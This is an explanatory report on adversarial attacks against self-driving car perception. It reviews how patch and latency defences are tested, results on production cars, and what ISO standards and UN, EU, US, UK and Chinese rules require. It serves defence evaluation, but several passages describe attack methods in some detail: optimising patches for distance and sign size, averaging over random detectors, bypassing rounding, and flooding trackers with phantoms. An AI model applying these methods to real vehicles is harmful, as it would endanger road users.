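An attacker who knows about TrackShield could try to create just enough phantoms to keep level 2 active. The car would then delete new tracks, so a latency attack could be used to hide pedestrians. Gu and colleagues did not test any attack designed with knowledge of the defence.

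They argue that a poor result on time is better than a late one, because other parts of the car can still respond to a poor result, while a stalled system leaves them with an outdated view of the road. This is true only if perception marks its result as unreliable. Otherwise, the planning module treats an almost empty list of detected objects as a clear road.

TrackShield already produces the information for such a warning, since at least one of its caps took effect in every attacked frame. But this also happened in 11.2% of clean frames, so a car that braked each time would brake constantly. It would be better to wait for a lasting signal, such as the three abnormal frames out of five that activate level 2. At 30 frames per second, three frames take 0.1 seconds, and a car at 40 km/h travels 1.1 metres in that time.

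After the warning, the planner should stop treating the camera's list of objects as complete. It should keep its own copy of the last reliable list and allow more space around each object as time passes. The tracker's 30-frame memory lasts only one second, which is too short because an emergency stop from 40 km/h takes 1.6 seconds even on a dry road.

LiDAR and radar can help if their data doesn't pass through the overloaded tracker. But the car should start slowing down at once rather than wait for them to find an obstacle, because LiDAR in the Autoware simulation detected the stalled vehicle very late in clear weather and not at all in rain. If the warning persists, the car should stop in a safe place. An attacker could still use phantom objects to make cars stop, which on a motorway would endanger the vehicles behind them.

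## How are defences tested, and do the results hold for production cars?

Results from openly available detectors have been a poor guide to how a complete driving system behaves. Patches that hid a stop sign in up to 71% of frames never made a simulated car miss its stop, and 28 of 30 attack combinations failed on four production cars. Both studies tested attacks rather than defences, so they don't measure how much a defence would help a production car, but they show that a developer could easily overestimate the benefit from detector results.

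### What each kind of test can show

Tests on stored images are cheap enough to cover thousands of cases. More realistic tests cost more per case, so they usually cover fewer.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stored images | Effect on many attacks and on ordinary pictures | Printing, camera, movement, driving |
| Printed patches outdoors | Whether a pattern survives printing, light and distance | Whether the car would drive differently |
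| Closed-loop simulation | Whether errors add up to a collision or a missed stop | Whether the simulated errors resemble real ones |
| Target chip with replayed sensor data | Latency and missed deadlines under attack | How the car's reaction would change the next picture |
| Vehicle on a track | The whole reaction, including the brakes | Rare situations, because there are few runs |
| Production car | Whether the finished product resists an attack | Why it does, because the network is secret |

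Tests on stored images are useful for ruling out defences. Using recorded video and OpenPilot's model, Chen and colleagues tested a defence that makes random changes to each picture, such as resizing it. For cars less than 20 metres ahead, it cut the average error in estimated distance under the strongest attack from 34 metres to 5. But for cars 60 to 80 metres ahead, the average error with the defence was more than 20 metres even when the pictures contained nothing worse than random noise, which is enough to reject this version without a road test.

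Some developers report how accurately their defence locates patches, but Zheng and colleagues found that this accuracy poorly predicts how well the defence protects the detector. NAPGuard, which uses a second detector to find patches, located them most accurately, but NutNet gave the best protection despite being only average at locating them.

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them from 3, 6 and 9 metres. The patches became weaker with distance, and the defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight ahead. A car at 40 km/h needs almost 9 metres just to brake, so at every distance tested it would be too late, or nearly too late, to stop.

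Testing on small robot cars is a cheap step between testing a chip on a desk and testing a full-size vehicle. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, drove two robot cars at 1 to 2 metres per second and logged steering, processing time and frame rate. One attack, which calculates its pattern in many steps, lowered the frame rate because the robot's own computer was doing the calculation, which a roadside attacker would do elsewhere.

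### Does a fooled detector make the car run a stop sign?

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, combined real signs with a simulated car. They chose some of the strongest published attacks on four detectors, printed the stop signs at full size and filmed them at the roadside from 45 to 4 metres away to measure how often each detector missed the sign at each distance. In the simulator, they deleted the sign from the detector's output at the same rate. The simulated system also included a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and OpenPilot's speed control method.

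The car stopped correctly in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), although the most successful attack had hidden the sign in 71.2% of frames on average. That average is misleading because YOLOv2, the old detector used to measure it, could not find even an ordinary stop sign from more than 20 metres away. Every frame beyond that distance therefore counted as a success for the attack. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 found the patched sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

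Results for the newer YOLOv3 detector show why the distance matters. At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to brake. In the 5 metres before the car had to start braking, the detector still found the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames, so the system was already tracking the sign when braking had to begin.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks in two ways. They optimised each patch only for the distances at which a missed detection could still prevent the car from stopping. They also changed how often each sign size appeared during optimisation. Earlier attacks used all sizes equally often, but an approaching car spends most of its time far from the sign, when the sign looks small. If the sign is s pixels wide, the number of frames in which it has that width is proportional to:

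1/s²

A width of 30 pixels therefore occurs four times as often as a width of 60. With both changes, the car ran the stop sign in 72% of runs on average, with a range of 10% to 100% depending on the detector and speed.

Gentler braking is more comfortable but can make a car easier to attack, and even the original attacks sometimes worked under it. Stopping from 35 mph takes about 20 metres at 6 m/s² and 36 metres at 3.4 m/s², so a car that brakes gently has to detect the sign from farther away, where the patch works better. One of the original attacks caused violations in up to 50% of runs with gentle braking and in none with hard braking.

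The finding that the original attacks were harmless also doesn't apply to pedestrians. An earlier pattern printed on a T-shirt, without any redesign, caused collisions in 60% to 100% of simulated runs at 35 mph.

The simulation may also have underestimated the attacks, because it deleted detections at random. With Apollo's settings, the tracker drops an object after six missed frames in a row. If an attack hides the sign in 60% of frames and each miss is independent, the chance that any given six frames are all misses is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. On a real road, neighbouring frames look alike, so misses probably cluster, which would make six in a row more likely.

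### Three attacks on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the sign recognition of four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. Each car was a Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 or Hyundai Tucson. They informed the manufacturers of the results and agreed not to publish which car was which, so a buyer can't find out which one was vulnerable.

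The researchers used three published attacks that hide signs, and made patches for each using two open detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Of the four cars, one recognised only stop signs, two only speed-limit signs and one both. That gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. They tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park in sunshine. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display didn't show the sign when the driver needed to react to it.

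All four cars displayed the ordinary signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6% on networks the patches weren't made for.

One of the three attacks had fooled an unnamed production car in its developers' own test but failed on all the cars tested here, so success on one car is weak evidence about others. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) also reported consistent success in real driving, but against only one commercial car. *Latency NMS Attacks* found that attacks that slow perception similarly failed to transfer between detectors.

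### How sign memory changes the odds

Part of the explanation may be that some cars keep signs in memory after they disappear from view. The researchers showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present until they had passed its position, whereas an ordinary tracker usually drops a missing object within three seconds.

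An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed during the whole approach. Suppose the approach consists of m periods, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds in period i with probability fᵢ. The chance of hiding the sign from the whole system is then:

f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

To create a false sign, the attacker has to succeed only once:

1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₘ)

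If a hiding attack succeeds 80% of the time in each of five periods, the car misses a real sign in only 33% of approaches, whereas an attack that creates a false sign works in 67% of approaches with a success rate of 20% per period. When Wang, Xie and colleagues recalculated results for the three hiding attacks on open detectors, average success rates fell from between 47.5% and 87.1% to between 5.2% and 45.1%.

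Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the car without it resisted all six stop-sign attacks, while two attacks fooled a car that had it. The production networks may make different mistakes from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

The low speed also favoured the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign, and at 30 mph less than 4. If a car needs one second to memorise a sign and an attack succeeds 90% of the time in each second, the formula gives a 9% chance of hiding the sign at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. The real attacks may have been much weaker than that, but a test at 5 mph can't show how well the cars would detect signs at normal speed.

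Three runs per combination are also few, since an attack that works 30% of the time will fail all three about a third of the time. The researchers estimate that 30 runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours, during which the daylight would have changed too much. An indoor hall with controlled lighting would avoid that problem, but they knew of no earlier research on self-driving security that had used one.

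They also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. The estimate counts all sales of the five possible brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands. The cars only had to display a sign, so the tests don't show how a self-driving car would brake, especially one that also has a map of stop signs.

### What both studies imply for defences

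Testing a defence on YOLOv5 with patches made for YOLOv5 shows how well it stops attacks that may not work on a production car. In 28 of the 30 combinations, a defence would have had nothing to fix. The cars could still be vulnerable, because an attacker can buy one and refine a patch by testing it on the car. To find out whether a defence helps, the manufacturer has to attack its own network, with full access to the weights, and then repeat the test with the defence switched on.

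The success rate per frame can also understate or overstate a defence's benefit. Suppose a defence lowers an attack's success in hiding a sign from 90% to 70% in each period. With sign memory and five periods, the share of missed signs falls from 59% to 17%. If a defence instead lowers an attack's success in creating a false sign from 30% to 10% per period, the car would still display a false sign in 41% of approaches. A defence against false signs therefore has to be much more reliable than one against hidden signs.

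Developers should report results by distance. A defence that restores detection of the stop sign only in the last 5 metres greatly improves the average over a short test drive but doesn't help a car that needs 15 metres to brake.

### AdROD with someone else's camera

A defence can do much worse in one test than in another. AdROD-I is the version of AdROD, the random ensemble by Wu and colleagues, that runs on every frame. Printed patches from the redesigned attack by Wang, Luo and colleagues succeeded against it around ten times as often in the vehicle security challenge, where others recorded the data, as in the developers' own road test.

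| | Developers' road test | Vehicle security challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Model not given | Allied Vision Alvium G1-510C, 74.5° wide view |
| Recording | Approach from 20 metres, speed not given | 20 km/h, 10 frames per second |
| Size of the physical sign | Not given | Not given |
| Size of the sign in the picture | Larger | Smaller |
| Patch | One version | Two, optimised at 640 × 640 and 1280 × 1280 pixels |
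| Attack success, no defence | 0% to 100%, depending on distance | 71.9% and 75.9% |
| Attack success, AdROD-I | 2.5% | 21.9% and 31.0% |
| Attack success, AdROD-II | 5.8% | 34.4% and 34.5% |

The wider view makes every object smaller in the picture. In an image 640 pixels wide, a sign 75 centimetres across and 10 metres away is about 32 pixels wide with this camera, compared with 51 for a 50° view. That leaves any detector fewer pixels to work with, including the ten that AdROD-I generates for each frame. But the patches changed along with the camera, so it's unclear from this test how much of the difference each caused.

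The two averages also cover different situations. The road test includes the stretch between 20 and 12 metres, where the patch had no effect even on the undefended detector, and this lowers the road-test average. It would be fairer to compare frames in which the sign appears the same size.

The challenge was only partly independent, because others recorded the data but Wu and colleagues designed the patches and evaluated the defence themselves. The percentages match 9 misses in 29 frames for one patch and 7 in 32 for the other. At 20 km/h, 29 frames cover about 16 metres, so they may come from a single approach. With so few frames, the true miss rate with this camera could be well above or below 31%.

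A 31% miss rate wouldn't necessarily make a car run the stop sign. If the nine misses were scattered, a tracker would fill in the missing detections. Even if all nine came in a row, the gap would last 0.9 seconds, or 5 metres at this speed. A car that had already confirmed the sign could still stop, but one that should have first detected it during the gap would react late. Wu and colleagues tested stopping only in simulation, not with the recordings from the challenge.

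### Why old attacks are a weak test

Both tests used patches designed to fool the undefended detector, not to get around AdROD. But *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that, in a fair test, the attacker should wait until the developer has fully specified the defence, then use everything known about it to design the attack. If the developer then changes the defence, the test has to start again. A carmaker would therefore need a new round of attacks after every software update that changes the detector or the defence.

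Even adaptive tests often miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 peer-reviewed defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the developers had already tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences. Most gave no more protection than having no defence at all.

Tramèr and colleagues didn't need new techniques to break the 13 defences they studied. Many developers had tested their defence with an attack designed for an earlier one, without adapting it. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those the developers had tried, and they often targeted the one or two parts on which the defence depended. No single attack worked on all 13, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this kind of test.

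The result shows that surviving its developer's own adaptive attack isn't strong evidence that a defence works. Surviving only old attacks is even weaker evidence. The tested defences protected networks that only classify an input, so the result doesn't prove that defences for detectors are equally weak. But in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, adaptive attacks also easily bypassed SAC, a defence for detectors.

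Some defences look strong only because they stop the attacker from calculating how to improve the patch. Rounding the colour values, for example, prevents the attacker from directly calculating how a small change to the patch affects the detector's error. The attacker can get around this by assuming, for this calculation only, that rounding leaves the picture unchanged, and then testing the finished patch against the real defence.

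The measured success rate also depends on how researchers count successes. If two attacks each succeed on 30% of the pictures, but on different ones, an attacker who can choose between them succeeds on 60%, even though the developer may report 30%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends using the best attack for each picture.

### Fair tests for random and on-demand defences

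A random defence such as AdROD-I prevents the attacker from knowing which detectors the car will use, but the attacker can still optimise a patch for the average detector. In each step, the attacker generates n detectors, calculates for each one how the patch should change, and follows the average direction:

g = (1/n) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

Here gᵢ is the best direction for detector i. With a small n, the direction depends heavily on chance, so the attacker needs more steps. A fair test starts from several patterns and increases both n and the number of steps until the success rate stops rising. The attack by Wu and colleagues became weaker when n rose from 2 to 10, so it probably needed more steps. Because the detectors change with every frame, the test should also repeat each approach with new random numbers and report the longest run of misses.

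An on-demand defence has more weak points, because the attacker can also target the alarm. Wu and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks only on AdROD-I, so their study doesn't show how well AdROD-II would resist them. AdROD-II's alarm ignores objects that shrink before they vanish, so an attacker with a projector could try to shrink the detected box a little in each frame until it disappears. Tests of AdROD-II should include this attack and objects hidden from the first frame.

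An attacker could also trigger the alarm on purpose, using a projector to repeatedly create and remove false objects. This could force AdROD-II to keep running all ten detectors, at 185 milliseconds per frame. A fair test of an on-demand defence therefore has to include latency attacks and count missed deadlines, even if the developer designed the defence only to prevent wrong results.

### What a latency result has to include

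The rules of the *MLPerf Automotive* benchmark are a good starting point for reporting the speed of a defence. A supplier may convert a trained network to lower-precision numbers but may not retrain it for the test. The converted driving networks must keep at least 99% or 99.9% of their original accuracy, depending on the task, so a supplier cannot gain speed by making the detector much less accurate.

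The benchmark can send each image only after the computer has finished the last, so no backlog can build up, or it can send images at a fixed rate, such as 15 per second, as a camera would. A defence that is slightly too slow for the fixed rate may look acceptable in the first test but fall further behind with every frame in the second.

A report on real-time performance should state at least the following:

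| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Chip, power mode and temperature | The same board runs more slowly at a lower power limit or when it overheats |
| Number precision, with the accuracy it achieves | 8-bit networks are faster but can lose accuracy |
| Image resolution and number of cameras | At 3840 × 2160 pixels, even the benchmark's small SSD detector had a tail latency of 592 ms on a data-centre card |
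| Confidence threshold and limits on boxes and tracks | A lower threshold sends more boxes to NMS; Wu and colleagues used 0.3, Gu and colleagues mostly 0.25 |
| Other programs running | They compete with the defence for memory and processors |
| Start and end of the measurement | Many figures leave out the camera, image preparation or tracking |
| How the images arrive | Only a fixed rate reveals a backlog |
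| Tail latency and longest run of late frames, with and without an attack | An average hides the frames that miss the deadline |

*MLPerf Automotive* covers several of these points but uses only ordinary driving scenes. On a data-centre card, its SSD detector took an average of 73 to 76 milliseconds for real pictures and 76 to 78 for computer-generated ones. The times were similar because the resolution determines most of the work. An attack that floods NMS or the tracker with phantom objects would add work that doesn't depend on resolution, so a good benchmark score doesn't show that a computer can withstand such an attack. The benchmark doesn't yet measure power, although its developers plan to add this.

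The benchmark's developers say there are strong signs that carmakers are starting to use its tests when they ask suppliers for quotations. A carmaker could ask for a second run with the defence switched on, using images that include recorded attacks and are sent at the camera's real frame rate.

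## What do standards and vehicle regulators require of such defences?

No standard or vehicle rule in force in December 2026 sets a pass mark for resisting adversarial patches, limits perception latency, or provides a certificate for an individual defence. Most require the manufacturer to identify risks, decide what to do about them and document the reasons. A manufacturer can therefore sell a car without a patch defence if it can justify that decision.

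### One patched stop sign and six standards

Six documents could apply when a patch hides a stop sign from a car's detector and the car drives through the junction without stopping. All six are voluntary, but a carmaker can require them in a supplier's contract, and an approval authority can use them to judge whether a manufacturer has met a legal requirement.

| Document | Question it answers | Does it cover the patched sign? |
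|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | What if the electronics or software malfunction? | No, because nothing has malfunctioned |
| ISO 21448 | What if a function works as designed but isn't good enough? | Only if the marking isn't an attack |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | How should engineers manage cybersecurity risks? | Yes, if the manufacturer counts the camera's view as a way to attack the car |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | How can engineers argue that AI in a vehicle is safe? | It covers the network's weakness, but its scope doesn't mention attacks |
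| ISO/TS 5083 | How should engineers design and test an automated driving system? | Partly, through guidance on AI and on cybersecurity |
| UL 4600 | Does the safety case cover everything it should? | Only as far as the manufacturer's own safety case does |

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed memory chip or a programming error. A detector that misses a sign with an attacker's patch on it isn't malfunctioning in this sense, so the standard's methods for finding and handling faults don't help. Its timing rules do affect any defence that shares a computer with safety-critical software. Engineers have to estimate an upper limit for the software's execution time and make sure that less critical programs can't delay more critical ones. They also have to work out how long a fault can last before it becomes dangerous, for which the standard gives a method but no fixed limit.

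ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but can't cope with a situation, such as a camera that can't make out a pedestrian against low sun. A stop sign with graffiti or an old sticker on it is another typical example. Engineers look for such situations and reduce the risk they cause. But the standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it covers a sticker that a teenager put on the sign for fun but not the same sticker if an attacker designed it to fool the detector.

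Ordinary graffiti and attacks cause the network to make the same mistake, and the same defence may correct it. But testing with ordinary graffiti isn't enough to cover attacks, because optimised patterns can cause much larger errors than random ones.

ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity risks to a vehicle's electronics, including their components and interfaces. An attacker with a printed patch controls part of what the camera delivers without touching the electronics, so an engineer can reasonably treat the patch as an attack. The engineer then rates how severe the harm would be and how feasible the attack is, given the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment it requires. In an example in the standard, a severe harm has a risk value of 5 out of 5 if the attack is highly feasible and 2 if its feasibility is very low. The manufacturer then decides whether to remove, reduce,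 share or accept the risk.

The standard prescribes the analysis but not its result, so two competent teams could reach opposite conclusions about the stop sign and both conform. One might note that most of the attacks tested on production cars failed, rate the attack's feasibility as very low and accept the risk. The other might argue that an attacker can buy the car and refine the patch until it works, and install a defence.

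### AI as the weak point and AI as the defence

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, is the document most directly about neural networks in cars. It addresses unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. A detector that misses a stop sign has produced an inadequate output, but neither the scope nor the table of contents mentions deliberate attacks.

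The document extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. Since ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, a manufacturer that follows all three could leave the patched sign to its cybersecurity team. That team might consider the problem a detector weakness and leave it to the perception engineers. Both readings are consistent with the standards, so the manufacturer has to decide explicitly who is responsible.

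ISO/PAS 8800 is more useful once a manufacturer has chosen a defence. It applies both to AI that performs a function and to AI that serves as a safety mechanism. If a safety argument relies on AdROD's generated detectors or on a network that finds patches, the manufacturer also has to argue that those networks are safe, and they need their own safety requirements, data and tests.

Several topics in ISO's contents list match problems with these defences:

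- Engineers have to re-evaluate the safety argument periodically while the cars are in use, which matters because attackers keep developing new patterns.
- After retraining a network, they have to consider validating and approving it again.
- An annex covers differences between the development computer and the one in the car. Quantisation is one source of such differences, and so is a slower chip.

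The annex is informative, so a manufacturer can conform without following it. ISO's August 2024 draft also lists robust learning there among the optional training measures.

There is no pass mark for these defences. According to the introduction to ISO's document, AI applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. The document instead helps engineers build an argument for their own project. ISO already lists it for revision, so a later edition could address attacks more directly.

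ISO/TS 5083 applies to complete automated driving systems at levels 3 and 4, where the car drives itself under certain conditions. Its Annex B applies the approach of ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems. The document also discusses where cybersecurity and safety overlap, which makes it the best of the ISO documents for bringing the cybersecurity and safety teams together. However, it offers only guidance and sets no acceptable miss rate for signs with adversarial patches.

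UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, starts from the safety case. It lists many hazards and possible gaps that the manufacturer must consider, and it requires an independent assessment. It also requires a security plan but largely leaves the plan's contents to other standards. It sets no pass/fail criteria for how the car performs on the road. An assessor can therefore object that a safety case ignores signs with adversarial patches, but UL 4600 doesn't specify how many of these signs the car must recognise.

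### Does UN Regulation 155 cover deceived sensors?

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval in the countries that apply it. In the EU, it has covered all new cars since July 2024. The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find, handle and monitor risks. To get each vehicle type approved, it must then assess the risks, protect the vehicle against them and test whether the protection works. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, notes that these requirements correspond closely to ISO/SAE 21434, so a manufacturer can use much of the same evidence for both.

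An annex lists threats that every manufacturer has to consider. They include manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor, and spoofed data, such as false satellite navigation signals. The list doesn't name printed patches, projected light or laser pulses aimed at LiDAR.

An authority could read the sensor entry broadly enough to include a camera, but the entry belongs to a group of threats involving physical manipulation of the vehicle's systems, and a patch stuck on a stop sign does not alter the vehicle. The definition of cybersecurity raises the same doubt. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, defines it as protecting vehicles and their functions from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". The patch can affect what the car does, but whether it threatens a component is open to argument.

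The regulation partly resolves this by requiring manufacturers to consider any other relevant risk. Attacks on stop signs have been published for years, so a manufacturer would find it hard to claim not to know about them. But it could still assess the risk, rate it as low and do nothing more.

The threat list may change. In September 2026, the UN group responsible for it invited participants to consider a general update, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which collects and summarises documents on vehicle regulation. The invitation came up in connection with remotely operated vehicles, so it doesn't mean the group plans to add attacks on perception.

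The same group is discussing a UK proposal that would let suppliers obtain cybersecurity approval for individual components. The proposal covers only components that draw power or read data through existing approved interfaces, so defences such as AdROD and TrackShield, which change what the planner receives, would not qualify. A box that only reads the camera data and records an alarm might qualify, but the approval would show that the box was secure, not that its alarm detected patches.

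### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two closely related texts on automated driving systems of level 3 and above. One is a UN Regulation, numbered 185 in the working papers, for countries that use type approval. The other, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as No. 26, is a Global Technical Regulation that countries with other approval systems can write into their own law.

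Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an estimate of about a month for entry into force, but a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July 2026 allowed six months for objections and still gave the regulation's number in square brackets. Unless more than a fifth of the participating parties object, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 and enter into force the same day.

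The central requirement is that the system drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must support this with a safety case, test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and keep monitoring it after sale. An authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system. A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the UN forum that they rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

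The comparison with a human driver could be the strictest requirement for defences against perception attacks. Most people would recognise a stop sign with a patterned sticker on it and stop. A car that drives on has done worse than a careful driver and probably broken the traffic rules, which the regulation requires it to follow. Unlike the ISO standards, this benchmark doesn't depend on whether the sticker was an accident or an attack.

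But an authority approves the car before anyone attacks it, so its decision depends heavily on which situations the manufacturer has to include in the safety case. The rules require the manufacturer to address reasonably foreseeable situations. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the US car industry, complains that the rules don't specify how to measure foreseeability or how many scenarios are enough. A manufacturer could argue that graffiti is foreseeable but a patch optimised against its secret network is not.

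The rules also contain cybersecurity provisions, which the UN cybersecurity group was still reviewing in September 2026. These build on existing law and don't add a separate test for attacks on perception. One proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, counts any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit as a reportable incident and refers to Regulation 155 for how to report it. It isn't clear that a road sign with an adversarial patch would count as such a threat.

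If the patch causes a serious crash, the manufacturer has to report it anyway. The draft thresholds the Alliance discusses include injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. A car that runs the stop sign without hitting anyone meets neither threshold. The manufacturer may not notice the failure, because a log that stores only detected objects will not contain the missed sign. To let the manufacturer find such cases, the car would have to store some camera images too, or compare its detections with a map.

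### Does any rule limit the response time?

Regulation 185 sets no number of milliseconds for perception. The closest thing to a limit is in UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for cars that keep their lane and speed automatically. If another vehicle cuts in, the car has to avoid a collision whenever the time to collision at that moment is greater than:

v / (2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v is the difference in speed between the two vehicles. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allow for the delay before the brakes take full effect. If the car is 40 km/h faster than the vehicle cutting in, the limit is 1.28 seconds, or a gap of about 14 metres.

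The rule applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² therefore has about 1.07 seconds from the first visible movement, and one that brakes harder has longer. This is enough for a slow defence. If AdROD-II takes 185 milliseconds per frame and the tracker needs three frames, processing them takes 555 milliseconds, which leaves about half a second for the camera, planning and brakes.

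By comparison, the pedestrian in the earlier town example leaves only 0.29 seconds for the whole reaction. Passing the cut-in test therefore doesn't show that a perception system would be fast enough in town. The test also doesn't require flooding the tracker with phantom objects. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles use a similar calculation for cut-ins.

These rules set limits on the reaction of the whole car, so a manufacturer can compensate for slower perception with stronger brakes. This is sensible, since a fast detector makes a pedestrian no safer if the brakes respond late. But an authority then has to test the car with all its defences running, both in normal traffic and during an attack. Otherwise, a defence that runs only when needed would pass the test while idle and could miss its deadline in a real attack.

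### How the EU, US, UK and China differ

The EU requires approval before sale, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the technical rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Separately, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It requires measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail), but sets no maximum attack success rate.

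Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2025) explain in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* that these requirements apply to cars only when the European Commission builds them into the technical rules for type approval. The researchers add that it isn't settled which AI systems in a car count as safety components, and the requirements apply only to those that do.

The AI Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people, so it should cover the detector. Under the narrower definition in EU machinery law, the product must be able to function without the component. That would exclude the detector, because a car can't drive itself without perception. A patch defence would fit both definitions, because the car can drive without it. If the EU adopted the narrower definition for vehicles, the defence could face stricter rules than the detector it protects.

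In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve them before sale. Federal safety standards must be objective and measurable, which makes it hard to turn "competent and careful" into a binding requirement. NHTSA can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk. It could therefore act against a car that is easily fooled by adversarial patches, but probably only after someone had demonstrated the problem.

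NHTSA describes the threat more clearly than the UN regulation does. Its voluntary 2022 cybersecurity guidance advises manufacturers to consider altered road signs, blinded cameras, spoofed LiDAR and inputs that cause false detections. Given this guidance, a manufacturer could hardly argue that an adversarial patch on a stop sign was unforeseeable, but the guidance doesn't require it to install a defence or achieve a particular result.

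US federal policy on automated driving is still developing. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) describes a review of how 81 existing safety standards apply to new vehicle designs, particularly automated ones. The agency also supported the UN talks on a global regulation and asked for public comments on the draft. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says countries in the agreement are expected to start incorporating all or part of the regulation into national law, or explain in writing why they can't. The June vote therefore created no new duty for US carmakers.

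The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark. When an authorised car is driving itself, the company that obtained the authorisation is responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driver's seat is largely protected from prosecution. If an adversarial patch on a stop sign caused such a car to run it, the regulator would take the matter up with the company. The law firm Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* notes that the government still has to develop the secondary legislation and guidance. It is not yet clear how the authorities will judge resistance to attacks.

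Under the UN rule for driver assistance systems that help with steering and speed, the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible for controlling the car, according to the text on EUR-Lex. If a patch on a stop sign makes the car fail to stop, the driver is legally expected to notice the sign. The patch fools the car's perception just as effectively with a driver watching, but the manufacturer can argue legally that it relies on the driver to correct the mistake.

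China's mandatory cybersecurity standard, GB 44495, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. It goes further than UN Regulation 155 in prescribing technical requirements and tests. Those requirements and tests cover external connections, communications, software updates and stored data, so they wouldn't show whether an adversarial patch fools the camera. China is also preparing its own rules for automated driving. Its representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that these rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A fixed limit on response time would fit more easily into such rules than into the UN text.

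### Should regulators check the process or test the car?

Supporters of process-based rules argue that a regulation shouldn't depend on today's technology. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) welcomes the UN rules because they set outcomes and leave the technical solution open. CLEPA represents European car suppliers, who would benefit from this freedom, but the research on patches supports their argument. If a regulator published a set of test patches, manufacturers could train their detectors on those patterns, and the cars might still be vulnerable to other patches.

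An official test would also become outdated, because an attacker can print and try a new pattern within a few days, while new rules can take years to enter into force. The UN group for emergency braking met in Tokyo in November 2026 to discuss tests with pedestrians at night, including the lighting and the dummies. It agreed on a timetable under which the new rules would enter into force in September 2028, with transition periods until 2030 or 2031.

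The case for fixed tests is that a well-documented process can still produce an unsafe car. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that regulating processes "does not establish a safety performance floor" and that the outcome depends on the judgement of the people involved. The two teams that assess the same stop sign differently are an example. The Alliance also argues that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as thoroughly as the UN rules envisage. If so, an authority might confirm that a safety case has a chapter on perception attacks but be unable to tell whether those attacks were a good test.

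The Alliance has its own interests too. It wants measurable requirements but objects to detailed rules on simulation, to pre-sale approval in the US and to any duty to use external reviewers. An internal reviewer may know the system better, but developers who attack their own defences often miss weaknesses, as Tramèr and colleagues found. This is a good reason for people who didn't build the defence to run at least the attack tests.

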